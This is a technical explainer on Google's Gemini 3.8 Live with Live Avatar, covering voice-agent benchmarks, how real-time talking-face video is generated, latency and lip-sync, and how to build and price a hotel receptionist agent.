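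ServiceNow's original study tested 12 systems. The median gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 44 percentage points on accuracy. No system scored above 0.5 out of 1 on both accuracy and experience in a single attempt. Accents and background noise lowered the scores by up to 0.31 on average.

Gemini 3.8 Live ranked first on EVA-Bench at launch, according to Wheatley, who doesn't give its score. Four months earlier, no system had reached 0.5 on both of the benchmark's measures, so the top-ranked model could still fail on many calls.

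### Rival models

At launch, Extended Thinking led the Speech to Speech Index with 82.6, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 Astra at 81.5 (Blake, 2026, *Google Gemini 3.8 Live Scores 82.6% in Speech AI*). Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, a later Chinese-language copy of the leaderboard, still gives Extended Thinking 82.6, but puts it behind SpaceXAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9 and GPT-Live-1 Astra at 83.2.

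By early December, Extended Thinking was eighth and Gemini 3.8 Live ninth:

| Model | Index | τ-Voice | Big Bench Audio | Preference (Elo) | Arena task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phonic 1.1 | 90.1 | 82.8% | 99.5% | 1051 | 93.0% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 85.5 | 71.6% | 98.5% | 1062 | 94.8% |
| Gemini 4 Live | 84.7 | 75.0% | 98.3% | 949 | 90.8% |
| GPT-Live-1 Astra | 83.3 | 74.5% | 90.1% | 984 | 88.3% |
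| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | 79.1 | 68.6% | 97.7% | 927 | 86.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 76.0 | 30.1% | 91.7% | 1063 | 94.6% |

Extended Thinking's score fell by 3.5 points during the autumn. Its results on Big Bench Audio and τ-Voice stayed the same, so the whole drop came from the arena. Its task success there fell from 89.1% to 86.0%, which accounts for less than a quarter of the drop. The rest must come from preference, so callers found Extended Thinking less appealing than at launch.

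Gemini 3.8 Live is level with Grok Voice 3.0 in both preference and arena task success, but far behind it on τ-Voice. It also scores 114 points higher on preference than its successor, Gemini 4 Live. That gap implies that callers would choose the older model in about two-thirds of direct comparisons, even though Gemini 4 Live answers much faster. Gemini 4 Live was new to the arena, so its rating may still change. Companies that had to stay with the older voice to keep their avatar may have lost little in simple calls, but they lost a lot in complicated ones.

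Small differences in the table don't mean much. In an earlier edition, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, most preference ratings had margins of error of nearly ±30 points. The τ-Voice scores also depend on who runs the test. Sierra gives xAI's Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 67%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) measured 52.1% for the same model.

The table also probably mixes results from versions 1.0 and 2.0 of τ-Voice. Artificial Analysis labels its chart as version 2.0, which has 150 tasks and a different simulated customer, and warns that the two versions aren't comparable. But OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 has exactly the same score as it did in June, which suggests that some results are from version 1.0. The two Gemini 3.8 models came out on the same day, so comparing them is safer than most comparisons in the table.

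GPT-Live-1 also ran with extra instructions for passing reasoning and tool calls from its voice model to a stronger model. Developers could try something similar with Gemini 3.8 Live by declaring a function that passes difficult requests to a text model. This might raise the completion rate while keeping the avatar, though customers would sometimes have to wait longer.

### Results with real customers

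Figures from real deployments are scarce. One comes from 11Sight, which sells AI agents that book appointments and close sales. In a testimonial on Google Cloud's blog, its chief technology officer, Farokh Eskafi, says the company's call resolution rate rose from 40% in February to 60% in November. He credits the integration of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, which is two generations older than Gemini 3.8 Live.

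If the figures are accurate, 11Sight's agents resolved an extra 200 of every 1,000 calls and still left 400 unresolved. That is a large improvement, but 11Sight probably changed other things over those nine months, such as its instructions to the agent or the software behind it. Eskafi doesn't define "resolution". Some companies count a call as resolved if the customer doesn't call back within a few days, which would include callers who gave up. Google chose the testimonial to promote its product, and probably wouldn't have quoted a company whose rate had stayed at 40%.

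eWeek's report on the trials at Verizon and The Home Depot has no resolution rates.

### Has anyone tested it with the avatar on?

No published test appears to measure how well an agent completes requests with Live Avatar switched on. All the scores above are for voice alone. In τ-Voice, the simulated customer reads a transcript of what the agent says instead of hearing it, so the agent's face would not affect how the customer behaves.

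Newer tests come closer to what happens at a hotel desk. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) covers customers who add, withdraw or reprioritize requests while tools are running in the background, like the guest who asks for a double room and then wants a twin. *μ-Bench* (2026) covers several people sharing one voice agent and names Gemini 3.8 Live among current commercial systems. In τ-Entity, another test that Artificial Analysis describes, the agent calls a customer of a hotel, clinic or garage to collect one missing detail, such as an email address, and has to get it right under three audio conditions. τ-Entity would be a good check on Google DeepMind's promise that its live models handle phone numbers and order IDs "reliably and accurately", but Wheatley's list of launch results doesn't include it.

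None of these tests evaluates an avatar's face. *DuplexWorld* (2026) compares earlier benchmarks on criteria such as naturalness, reliability and whether the agent can listen while it speaks, but not on whether they include an avatar.

If the avatar only animates speech the model would have produced anyway, the completion rate should stay about the same. But people may talk differently to a face. A guest might nod instead of saying "yes", for example, and if the nod falls between two camera images, the agent might never get the confirmation it needs to change the booking.

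A company could test whether the avatar affects task completion by giving similar customers the same tasks with the avatar on and off, then comparing the final state of its database. For testing voice alone, Google's *How to Evaluate Live & Voice Agents in ADK* describes a tool in its Agent Development Kit that creates a simulated customer, plays the customer's speech to the agent and scores the spoken replies. The company would still need real people to compare results with and without the avatar, because a simulated customer that only speaks can't use gestures such as nodding.

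## How is a talking face generated in real time?

Software can animate a talking face from one picture of a character and audio of its voice. To do this live, it generates the video in short chunks, often about half a second long, and sends each one while generating the next. Until recently, the most realistic video models needed more than a minute of computing for each second of video. In late 2025, researchers got one of the largest to keep pace with speech, but the face still took over a second to start moving.

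It is unclear whether Live Avatar works this way. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index of short documents on the design and testing of its models, had no entry for Live Avatar's video model in late November 2026. The closest entry covers the Gemini 3.8 audio models, and its title lists only two models for conversation and two for reading text aloud. No technical report on the avatar has surfaced either. McNeal describes a persona that "combines real-time video generation with speech models", a description that would fit most of the systems other companies and universities have published.

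Confusingly, one of those systems shares the name Live Avatar. It comes from Alibaba and four universities and is unrelated to Google's feature.

### From a photo to a moving mouth

The software first compresses the avatar's picture with an encoder, a type of neural network. The encoder might turn 720 by 400 pixels into a grid of 90 by 50 points, with several numbers at each point. Generating video on this smaller grid takes far less computing than working on pixels directly.

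A second encoder turns the voice into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each short stretch of sound. The features for the "m" in "room" differ from those for the "oo" before it, so the generator can learn to close the lips for one and round them for the other. The features also capture loudness and pitch, which help the generator animate the rest of the face because people tend to move their head and eyebrows when they stress a word.

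The generator then produces the next chunk of video. Alibaba's system, described in *Live Avatar* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), gives its generator the compressed picture, the sound features for that chunk, a text prompt and a record of the last four chunks. That record keeps the movement continuous. A decoder turns the result back into pixels. The software then matches each frame to its place in the sound and sends the two together.

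*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey of AI video research, starts its account of earlier systems with Wav2Lip, which edits only the mouth region, and SadTalker, which predicts expressions and head movements for a 3D model of the face. Later systems such as EMO and Hallo generate the whole moving portrait from sound, and VLOGGER adds the upper body and hands. A virtual receptionist would look dubbed if only its mouth moved, because the jaw, cheeks and eyes also move during speech.

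Microsoft's VASA-1 showed in 2024 that a realistic talking face could be generated live on a single consumer graphics card. It produced video of 512 by 512 pixels at up to 40 frames per second, with a starting delay of 170 milliseconds. VASA-1 was fast because its diffusion model generated only a compact description of the expression and head movement, and a second network drew the face from that description. This method suits a talking head, but hands and clothing are harder to draw from so little information.

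### Why ordinary video diffusion is too slow

Most of the newer systems generate the full picture with diffusion. A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged video. During training, software mixes a real clip with random noise, which looks like the static on an untuned television, and the model learns to work out what to remove. Huang and colleagues define the mixture as

x_t = (1 − s) · x_0 + s · x_T

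where x_0 is the clean clip, x_T is pure noise, and s runs from 0 to 1. If s is 0.75, the mixture is a quarter clip and three-quarters noise. The model learns to predict x_T − x_0, the difference between the noise and the clip. Subtracting a little of that difference moves the mixture slightly closer to clean video.

To make a new video, the software starts from pure noise and repeats the subtraction many times. Removing all the noise in one step tends to produce a blur, because at the start the avatar's head could plausibly be tilted left, tilted right or upright, and the model averages the possibilities. After a few small steps the position of the head is settled, and later steps can add the teeth and eyelashes.

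Each step requires running the whole model at least once. Huang and colleagues' model has 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns). Before they sped it up, it ran 80 times for each chunk and produced 0.29 frames per second on one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. At that rate, one second of video at 25 frames per second would take 86 seconds to generate.

An ordinary video diffusion model would be unsuitable for conversation even on faster chips. It generates all the frames of a clip together, and each frame depends on later frames as well as earlier ones. This makes the motion smooth, but no frame is ready until they all are. The model also needs the sound for the whole clip in advance, and a voice agent that has just begun its answer hasn't produced the rest yet.

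### From 80 passes to four

Developers reduce the number of steps through distillation, in which a fast student model learns from a slow teacher. If the student were trained to match the teacher's videos one by one, the blurring problem would return, because many different videos fit the same sentence.

Huang and colleagues use distribution matching distillation. The student makes a video, then a second network estimates what change would make it more typical of the teacher's output, and a third estimates what change would make it more typical of the student's. The difference between the two estimates gives the correction. After this training, the student needs only four steps.

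The student also has to generate video in order, which researchers call causal generation. It produces chunks of 12 frames, and each frame can depend on the others in its chunk and on earlier chunks, but not on later ones. During this stage of training, the student continues from its own previous output because it will have no real footage to continue from in a live conversation.

Huang and colleagues measured how much each change contributed:

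| Setup | H100 chips | Frames per second | Wait for first frame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 1 | 0.29 | 45.5 s |
| After distillation | 1 | 3.66 | 4.56 s |
| One denoising step per chip | 4 | 10.16 | 4.73 s |
| Decoding on a separate chip | 5 | 20.88 | 2.89 s |
| Low-level software improvements | 5 | 45.2 | 1.21 s |

Distillation made the model about 13 times faster, but it still ran far below 25 frames per second. Splitting each chunk across four chips raised the rate only slightly, to 4.50. Giving each chip its own step worked better, because the first chip can start a new chunk while the second does the next step on the previous one, as on an assembly line. More chunks come out per second, but each one still has to pass through all the chips, so the wait for the first frame didn't improve in that row.

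The final system generates video at 720 by 400 pixels. That is fine for a small window on a support page but would look soft on a large lobby screen. Training it took 128 H100 chips and 400,000 clips of people talking.

Somewhat surprisingly, the student's videos scored higher than the teacher's, 4.51 to 4.29, on an automatic measure of picture quality. Huang and colleagues point out that distilled models tend to concentrate on typical outputs, which can raise such scores. It may also make the videos less varied. A receptionist with only a few ways of smiling might look good in a ten-second clip but become repetitive over a long check-in.

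*JoyStreamer-Flash* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system from the Chinese retailer JD that needs only one chip but runs at 16 frames per second, so each frame lasts 62.5 milliseconds. The lips may close for less than a tenth of a second to make a "p" or a "b", so the closure could appear in only one frame, whereas at 25 frames per second it would usually appear in two.

Both of these systems need the voice first. *Omni-LiveAvatar* (2026) describes a model that generates the voice and the picture together. Distillation made it 33 times faster than its teacher model, LTX-2, and it runs in real time on one Nvidia H200. It was designed for videos of about a minute, which is short for a support call. Generating both together lets the model plan a word and its mouth movement at once, but such a model would be harder to combine with an existing speech model that already decides what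 to say and how to say it. Google sells Gemini 3.8 Live both with and without a face, which suggests that it also generates the voice first, though that is only a guess.

### How long does the customer wait?

Huang and colleagues use "real-time" to mean that their system generates video faster than the video plays, not that it answers quickly.

At 25 frames per second, a chunk of 12 frames covers 480 milliseconds of speech, so the generator has to finish a chunk at least that often on average to avoid stalling. Alibaba's system generates 45.2 frames per second and finishes a chunk about every 265 milliseconds, well within that limit. The first chunk takes about 1.21 seconds because it has to go through four steps of about 265 milliseconds each, which add up to 1.06 seconds. Decoding and other work presumably account for the remaining 0.15 seconds.

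A rough budget for a hotel agent with a generator like Alibaba's might look like this:

| Stage | Time |
| --- | --- |
| The speech model produces its first sound | 1,000 ms |
| It produces 480 ms of speech, at twice speaking speed | 240 ms |
| The generator makes the first chunk of video | 1,210 ms |
| The video reaches the guest's screen | 100 ms |
| **Total** | **2,550 ms** |

The first figure is slightly too low, since Gemini 3.8 Live takes more than a second, and the second and fourth are assumptions. Without the avatar, the guest would hear the answer after about 1.1 seconds. With it, the voice can't start until the picture is ready, so the guest waits more than twice as long. A generator that starts as quickly as VASA-1 would cut the total to about 1.5 seconds.

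Real networks can add more delay than the table assumes. Huang and colleagues report a delay of about three seconds for their system, including the time to send the video, and concede that this is too slow for seamless conversation.

Developers can shorten the wait by making the first chunk smaller. Four frames cover 160 milliseconds of speech, so the generator can start sooner and has less to compute. The software could also show the avatar taking a breath or glancing up during the wait, since neither movement has to match words. How much of this Google does is unknown. A company can still measure the delay by filming a conversation and counting the frames between the guest's last word and the avatar's first lip movement.

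Generation delay also matters when a customer interrupts. The voice can stop immediately, but in a system like Alibaba's, new video of a closed mouth would take about 1.2 seconds to appear. Until then, the avatar would have to freeze or keep mouthing words in silence, unless the developers add a shortcut such as blending into a stored image of it at rest. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* treats the delay between a command and its visible effect as a separate criterion from frame rate. Its example of mid-stream control is Vidu S1, which lets users redirect a character by voice.

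### When the lips and the voice don't match

Television viewers begin to notice a mismatch between sound and picture when the sound is about 45 milliseconds early or 125 milliseconds late, according to recommendation BT.1359 from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications standards. They find it unacceptable at about 90 milliseconds early or 185 late. At 25 frames per second, the voice can therefore be about one frame early or three frames late before people notice.

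People may tolerate late sound better than early sound because they are used to it. The voice of someone ten metres away arrives about 30 milliseconds after the sight of their lips moving, and in everyday life the voice never arrives first.

An avatar's generator needs the sound before it can draw the lips, so when something goes wrong, the lips are likely to lag behind the voice. A developer who isn't sure of the timing should delay the voice slightly.

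*The Avatar in the Conference Call* (Pan, 2026) gives the same two limits for noticing a mismatch but appears to have swapped them, allowing 125 milliseconds for early sound and 45 for late sound. A developer who followed those figures could let the lips fall three frames behind the voice, the fault that Pan says makes viewers decide a face is fake.

Wrong mouth shapes are harder to fix than a constant delay, which is easy to correct once measured. They can also change what people hear. In an illusion called the McGurk effect, people who hear "ba" while watching someone say "ga" often report hearing "da". An avatar that reads out a booking code with the wrong lip movements could make a "B" sound like a "D", even if the audio is correct.

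Researchers usually measure lip-sync with SyncNet, a network that Joon Son Chung and Andrew Zisserman published in 2016. It takes a fifth of a second of video of the mouth and a fifth of a second of sound, and turns each into a list of numbers. The closer the two lists are, the better the match. The software repeats the comparison with the sound shifted earlier and later, which gives two scores:

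- Sync-D is the smallest distance at any shift, so lower is better.
- Sync-C is the median distance minus the smallest one, so higher is better. A high score means that the sound fits the lips much better at one timing than at the others.

Sync-C and Sync-D are both calculated at the time shift that best matches the sound to the lips, so a video whose sound is 200 milliseconds early throughout can score as well as one with perfect timing. A buyer who sees only these two scores should also ask for the offset in milliseconds.

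Lip-sync also depends on how many steps the generator takes. When Huang and colleagues cut their model from four steps to two, the lip-sync score Sync-C fell from 7.03 to 6.41, but the first frame arrived in 0.68 seconds instead of 1.21. They explain that the early steps determine most of the motion, and a two-step model has too little time for them. A company might prefer the quicker version for short answers, but it should check how the lips look when the avatar reads names and numbers.

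### Why does the face drift?

In a long conversation, the avatar's hair may change, its skin may turn grey, or it may gradually start to look like someone else. Each chunk builds on the previous ones, so a flaw in one can carry into the next and grow. A ten-minute conversation contains 1,250 chunks of 480 milliseconds. If each chunk preserved 99.9% of the avatar's likeness and the losses multiplied, only 29% would remain. Real drift is less regular, but the calculation shows why a flaw too small to see in one chunk can ruin a long call.

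Huang and colleagues identify three causes and have a remedy for each.

The generator uses the record of recent chunks to continue the motion, but it can also copy flaws from that record, such as a smudge on the cheek. Huang and colleagues therefore keep the record noisy, which hides fine detail but leaves the broad movement visible. The generator then has to take the details of the face from the clean reference picture.

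A real photo differs slightly in colour and lighting from the pictures the model generates. Over thousands of chunks, this difference can shift the video towards odd colours. The software therefore replaces the photo with the model's first generated frame as the reference. However, any mistake in that frame, such as a misdrawn logo on the uniform, could stay for the whole conversation.

The generator tracks how far apart in time the pictures are, but it was trained on clips of about three seconds. Ten minutes into a call, the reference picture is much further back than anything in training, so the generator uses it less. The software fixes this by adjusting the reference's position so that it always appears a normal distance away.

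To check the remedies, Huang and colleagues removed them one at a time and generated videos of over five minutes. They measured identity by comparing each video with the reference picture on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The full system scored 0.97. Without the noisy record it scored 0.81, and without the position adjustment 0.86, with visible changes to the hair and facial features. Without the swapped reference it still scored 0.96, but the picture turned grey.

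The lip-sync score (Sync-C) hardly changed across these tests, staying between 7.14 and 7.29, so a good score does not mean the face is stable.

The comparison with other systems shows how badly a face can drift. "Short" videos lasted about ten seconds and "long" ones over five minutes.

| System | Parameters | Frames per second | Sync-C, short → long | Identity, short → long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
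| Alibaba's Live Avatar | 14 billion | 45.2 | 7.03 → 7.16 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Ditto | 0.2 billion | 21.8 | 4.09 → 3.98 | 0.99 → 0.97 |
| StableAvatar | 1.3 billion | 0.64 | 3.42 → 1.97 | 0.93 → 0.94 |
| Hallo3 | 5 billion | 0.26 | 4.74 → 6.18 | 0.94 → 0.83 |
| Wan-S2V | 14 billion | 0.25 | 5.89 → 6.04 | 0.95 → 0.80 |
| OmniAvatar | 14 billion | 0.16 | 6.77 → 8.00 | 0.95 → 0.66 |

OmniAvatar has the best lip-sync score in the long videos and by far the worst identity score. Huang and colleagues suspect that a generator can match the sound better when it no longer has to preserve a particular face. Hallo3 and Wan-S2V show the same pattern more weakly. Ditto keeps the face stable because it edits an existing picture instead of generating a whole new one, but its lips match the sound much less closely.

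Huang and colleagues designed this test, and it has only 15 long videos, so small differences in the table mean little. But the drop in OmniAvatar's identity score is too large to explain that way. The case for the remedies is also stronger because Li and colleagues at JD arrived at similar ones. They add noise to the previous frames and reset the time positions. They also use extra steps on the first frames, since any flaw there can affect everything after it.

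Huang and colleagues report stable video for more than 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, which is longer than almost any support call. Their remedies rely on the scene barely changing, which suits a receptionist who stays behind a desk. A fixed reference picture would hinder an avatar that had to change its appearance, such as one that put on a coat and led guests to a virtual pool. Vidu S2, another system in the survey, lets users replace the reference during the stream, which could help.

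### Mouth shapes in other languages

Google promises that the avatar's lips will adapt to each of its 97 languages. A generator that works from sound can handle a switch from English to Japanese mid-sentence without identifying the language or loading anything new. But it must have been trained to match the sounds of both languages to mouth movements.

Many speech sounds look alike. English speakers close their lips in much the same way for "p", "b" and "m", so "pat", "bat" and "mat" are hard to tell apart by sight. Researchers call a group of sounds with the same visible shape a viseme. Many of the differences between languages are also invisible. Mandarin tones come mainly from the vocal cords, and several Arabic consonants come from deep in the throat, so an avatar could get the lips roughly right in both languages without having learned much about those sounds.

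Lip rounding is easier to see. French speakers say the vowel in "tu" with the tongue near its position for "ee" but with rounded lips. Most varieties of English have no such vowel. A generator trained only on English might spread the lips for "tu", and a French guest would probably find the result odd without knowing why.

Mouth shapes also depend on what comes next. In "Sue", English speakers usually round their lips during the "s", before the vowel starts, but in "see" they don't. A generator that works in 12-frame chunks can get this right if both sounds are in the same chunk. If the chunk ends during the "s", the generator hasn't received the vowel yet. It could wait for a little more sound before drawing each chunk, but that would delay the reply to the customer. The best amount of extra sound may vary by language, since speakers of some languages start rounding their lips earlier than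 others.

Training data probably matters more than any of this. Alibaba's system learned from AVSpeech, a large collection of online videos of people talking. AVSpeech includes many languages, but online video has far more English than Icelandic. A rarer language can still benefit from sounds it shares with common ones, but the system is likely to do worse on that language's unusual sounds and sound combinations.

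In *MultiTalk*, a 2024 paper on animating 3D heads, Kim Sung-Bin and colleagues reported that existing systems lip-synced less accurately to speech in other languages. They attributed this to a lack of varied training data, so they collected more than 420 hours of video in 20 languages and built a model that adjusts its mouth movements to the language. Their work concerns 3D heads, not photorealistic video, but both kinds of system have to learn from examples how lips move with sounds.

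Huang and colleagues report their results by video length, not by language, so a high average could hide poor performance in some languages. SyncNet was trained on BBC television, which is mostly in English, so its scores may also be less reliable for sounds that are rare in those broadcasts. Google's public evidence is its demonstration in English and Japanese, which doesn't cover the other 95 languages.

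A hotel could cheaply test the avatar's lip movements in a language by showing native speakers two clips, one with the correct soundtrack and one with a different sentence of the same length. If they can't tell which soundtrack is correct, the lips aren't following the words. The hotel could also add background noise to the correct clip and compare how many words people catch with and without the picture. Good lip movements should help, as they do in face-to-face conversation.

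### What does the face do while the customer talks?

People show that they are listening by nodding, changing their expression and looking at the speaker while the other person is still talking. A receptionist who stared blankly while a guest described a lost suitcase would seem rude.

The simplest method is to play a short loop of the avatar blinking and shifting slightly. This takes almost no computation, but the avatar would look the same whether the guest was joking or reporting a theft.

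Another option is to keep the generator running and feed it silent audio. The face then moves naturally, but not in response to the guest. A generator trained on videos of people talking may also make the face look about to speak, because silence in those videos mostly occurs when a speaker pauses between phrases. Guests might take that as a sign to stop talking.

The generator also needs information about the customer so that the avatar can react. *Avatar Forcing*, a 2026 paper by Taekyung Ki and colleagues, describes a system that uses the user's voice and movements as well as the avatar's speech. It can respond to a nod or a laugh in about half a second. In the researchers' comparison, people preferred it to an earlier interactive system more than 80% of the time.

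Ki and colleagues taught the avatar to react without having people label good and bad reactions. They generated some examples without any information about the user, in which the avatar moved plausibly but ignored the user. They then trained the model to avoid that behaviour and to favour videos in which the avatar responded.

With one camera image per second, Gemini 3.8 Live would have trouble helping an avatar react to gestures, but the avatar could still react to a laugh, a sigh or a rise in the guest's voice. A separate program on the hotel's screen could track the guest's face at a higher rate, if Google allowed it to control the avatar. McNeal quotes Google's promise of "natural expressions", but that could refer only to the avatar's face while it speaks.

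Nodding can be risky in customer service because listeners often nod to mean "go on", but speakers can take it as a "yes". If a hotel guest says, "So I can cancel for free until Friday," and pauses, an avatar that has learned to nod during pauses may appear to confirm a policy that the model hasn't checked. The transcript wouldn't show the nod, so the hotel would have trouble settling the dispute unless it had kept the video. A cautious developer might limit the listening avatar to eye contact, blinking and small changes of expression, and have it express agreement only in speech.

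## What does a company need to build and run a Live Avatar agent?

To run a Live Avatar agent, a company needs a Google Cloud project, a server between its customers and Google, and functions that link the agent to the company's systems. At Google's prices in early December 2026, a ten-minute call costs roughly $2.40 with the avatar and 54 cents without it. Long calls need extra handling because each connection ends after about ten minutes and the agent may lose the early part of the conversation.

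Google Cloud confirms the general release includes both the avatar and the speech model. Developers can try the speech model in Agent Studio, Google's testing site, before writing any code.

### Setting up a hotel receptionist

According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API reference*, the API authenticates only servers, so a guest's browser should send speech to Google through the hotel's server, which holds the login credentials. If the credentials were in the web page, a guest could copy them and run other agents at the hotel's expense.

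The hotel's server opens a WebSocket, a connection that lets both sides send data at any time. The server's first message contains the model's name, the agent's instructions, the tools and the avatar settings. The server must wait for Google to confirm this setup before sending anything else.

Google's *AvatarConfig*, a reference page for Java programmers, lists four avatar settings:

| Setting | What it controls |
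| --- | --- |
| Avatar name | Which preset avatar appears |
| Custom avatar | The reference image, for companies that Google has approved |
| Video bitrate | How much data each second of compressed video uses |
| Audio bitrate | How much data each second of compressed sound uses |

There is no setting for resolution, background or mood. The developers can check the resolution in the first video they receive. If the hotel wants a particular background, it would presumably have to put it in the reference image.

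Developers choose the voice separately from the avatar's face, so they need to check that the two match. Google offers 30 ready-made voices and can also replicate a custom one.

Google Cloud generally requires developers to declare every function at the start of a session, but Gemini 3.8 Live is an exception. Google Cloud's *开始和管理实时会话*, a Chinese-language guide to managing live sessions, describes a message that replaces the agent's instructions or tools during a conversation. The hotel could start with the check-in functions and add spa booking once the guest has a room. The new list replaces the old one, so if the developers sent only the spa function, the agent could no longer look up the guest's reservation. Google Cloud also warns that these updates can slow the model, so developers should use them sparingly.

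Some companies already connect their software to AI models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for tools. Google's basic programming kit doesn't run MCP tools automatically in a live session, according to Google Cloud. Developers can write the code to run them or use Google's Agent Development Kit, which runs them automatically.

### Getting the avatar onto the screen

Google sends the avatar as MP4, a common video format that can hold picture, sound and their timing. The API produces its output as fast as it can instead of at playback speed, so the hotel's software has to queue the video and play it at normal speed. The queue also keeps the video playing through short network delays. As with a voice-only agent, the software has to empty the queue when a guest interrupts.

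The right bitrate depends on the connection. At 1.5 million bits per second, five minutes of avatar speech uses about 56 megabytes. A lobby screen with a wired connection could handle a higher bitrate, while a guest on a weak mobile connection may need a lower one. Too low a bitrate will blur the mouth, making lip-sync much less useful. Google charges for avatar video by the second, so a higher bitrate shouldn't change the generation price.

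WebSockets deliver data strictly in order, so one lost piece can hold up everything behind it. WebRTC, the standard that browsers use for video calls, can skip data that arrives too late. For websites and mobile apps, Google Cloud recommends an integration from Daily, which makes tools for live video. The hotel should check that its chosen partner's integration passes on the avatar's video as well as its voice.

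The developers also need to plan for answers that stop halfway. Google's server can end a turn because the video failed a safety check, an image contained a celebrity, or the model wrote an invalid tool call. Google shares this list of reasons with other products, so some may never occur with an avatar. The hotel's software could retry the tool call, or open a new voice-only session if the video fails, so that a guest isn't left looking at a silent avatar.

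### Passing the guest to a person

Google provides a reference design for transfers between AI agents, in which a general agent greets the customer and then passes the conversation to a specialist agent, such as one that books flights. For transfers to a human, a hotel can declare its own function, perhaps named "get_receptionist". When the model calls this function, the hotel's software alerts the staff and sends them the conversation so far.

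The receptionist needs a transcript and the hotel's own log of the agent's tool calls and their results. If the agent told the guest that a room was ready even though the tool call failed, the transcript alone would make the booking look complete, but the log would show the error.

Developers have to turn transcription on. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists transcript text at $4.50 per million tokens. Google estimates elsewhere that speech produces about 175 text tokens a minute, so transcribing ten minutes would cost less than a cent.

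The hotel shouldn't rely on the model alone to decide when a guest needs help. Its software could also call the receptionist, for example after two failed tool calls or when the guest presses a "talk to a person" button. Once the receptionist takes over, the software should close the session, because Google charges for incoming audio even if the agent says nothing.

### How long can a conversation last?

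Each connection to Google lasts about ten minutes. Google's server sends a warning 60 seconds before the end, so the hotel's software has time to let the avatar finish its sentence. The software can then open a new connection and send a session handle, a code that identifies the conversation to continue. It can do this any number of times.

Session resumption is off by default, so a hotel that forgets to turn it on will cut off any guest whose check-in takes more than ten minutes. Developers should also test what the guest sees when the session resumes. The conversation history carries over, but the avatar might freeze briefly or jump to a different pose.

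If a guest says "actually, make it a twin" as the connection changes, Google's saved copy of the conversation may not include it. An optional "transparent" mode reports which messages from the hotel's software the copy includes, so the software can resend only the missing ones.

Google Cloud's guide gives 24 hours in one passage as the time a broken session stays available, but in another it states that the server usually discards the session after about ten minutes. The longer figure may be the maximum time for storing the data. The hotel should plan for ten minutes, which is enough if a guest's phone switches from wi-fi to mobile data. If the guest comes back after lunch, the agent will need a summary that the hotel saved itself.

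Without compression, which removes older parts of the conversation, Google Cloud also limits the whole session to 15 minutes with audio alone and two minutes with audio and video. It attributes these limits to the context window, the amount of material the model can consider at once.

The numbers don't fit the current window, however. Audio uses 25 tokens per second and camera video uses 258, for a total of 283. Gemini 3.8 Live has a window of 128,000 tokens, which would take about 7.5 minutes to fill:

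128,000 ÷ 283 ≈ 452 seconds

The two-minute and 15-minute limits fit an older window much better. According to Google Cloud, a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio had a default window of 32,000 tokens, which audio with video would fill in 113 seconds. If the guest's microphone is on throughout and the agent speaks half the time, audio alone would use an average of 37.5 tokens per second and fill the window in about 14 minutes. Judging by this arithmetic, Google probably kept the old limits in its guide after enlarging the window.

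The guide doesn't specify whether the avatar's own video counts towards the window, but it almost certainly doesn't. Google counts avatar video at 6,192 tokens per second, so if it did, 21 seconds of speech would fill the window, which is barely enough time for the agent to answer a simple question.

It is less clear whether a call with an avatar but no camera counts as "audio and video" for the two-minute limit. The safest approach is to turn compression on for every avatar call, since Google Cloud says it lets a conversation continue indefinitely.

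### What does the agent forget?

Compression removes the oldest turns. Developers set a trigger size and a target size. When the history grows beyond the trigger, Google's server cuts it down to the target. The guide also mentions summarizing old turns instead of deleting them, but it gives developers no setting for this.

Google Cloud's sample code has a trigger of 10,000 tokens and a target of 512, which would work very badly for a check-in. After 10,000 tokens, or less than seven minutes of speech, the server would keep only the last 512, about 20 seconds. The agent would lose the guest's name, the booking number and the reason for the call.

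A trigger of 100,000 tokens and a target of 60,000 would be much safer. A ten-minute voice call contains about 15,000 tokens of speech, so it would end long before the server removed anything. If the camera were also on, the history would reach the trigger in about six minutes, and the server would then cut it to the last three and a half minutes.

Camera images are therefore the main cause of forgetting, so the hotel could send them only when the agent needs to see something. Five seconds of a guest holding up a passport would use about 1,300 tokens, compared with about 155,000 if the camera ran for ten minutes.

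The hotel can also preserve important facts by putting them in the agent's instructions, which stay in effect for the whole session. Once the guest has confirmed a surname, room type and departure date, the hotel's software could add all three in one update. This is safer than relying on the conversation history because the software can copy the details directly from the booking system.

### What does a ten-minute call cost?

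A minute of speech costs 1.8 cents for the agent's voice and another 37 cents for its face. Google charges $12 per million tokens for voice and only $1 per million for avatar video, but a second of video uses almost 250 times as many tokens as a second of voice.

The video rate is exactly 24 times the 258 tokens that Google charges for one input image, which suggests that the avatar runs at 24 frames per second.

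Google charges for the avatar only while it speaks, so a guest can look for a booking number without adding to the avatar charge. But a wordy agent is expensive, since even a ten-second welcome costs about six cents with the avatar, or more than $6,000 over 100,000 calls.

The conversation's history costs more than most people would expect. On every turn, Google charges again for everything still in the context window. Suppose a call has 20 turns, and in each one the guest speaks for 15 seconds and the agent answers for 15 seconds. Each turn adds 750 tokens of audio. By the last turn, Google is charging for the previous 19 turns as well as the new one. Over the whole call, these repeats add up to 142,500 tokens:

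750 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 19) = 142,500

| Item | Tokens | Without avatar | With avatar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guest's speech, 5 minutes | 7,500 | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Agent's speech, 5 minutes | 7,500 | $0.09 | $0.09 |
| Earlier turns, charged again | 142,500 | $0.43 | $0.43 |
| Avatar video, 5 minutes | 1,857,600 | – | $1.86 |
| **Total** | | **$0.54** | **$2.40** |

The table assumes that Google charges its incoming audio rate, $3 per million tokens, for all the repeated speech. It leaves out the agent's instructions and any reasoning, which Google also charges for. Instructions of 2,000 tokens would add about three cents.

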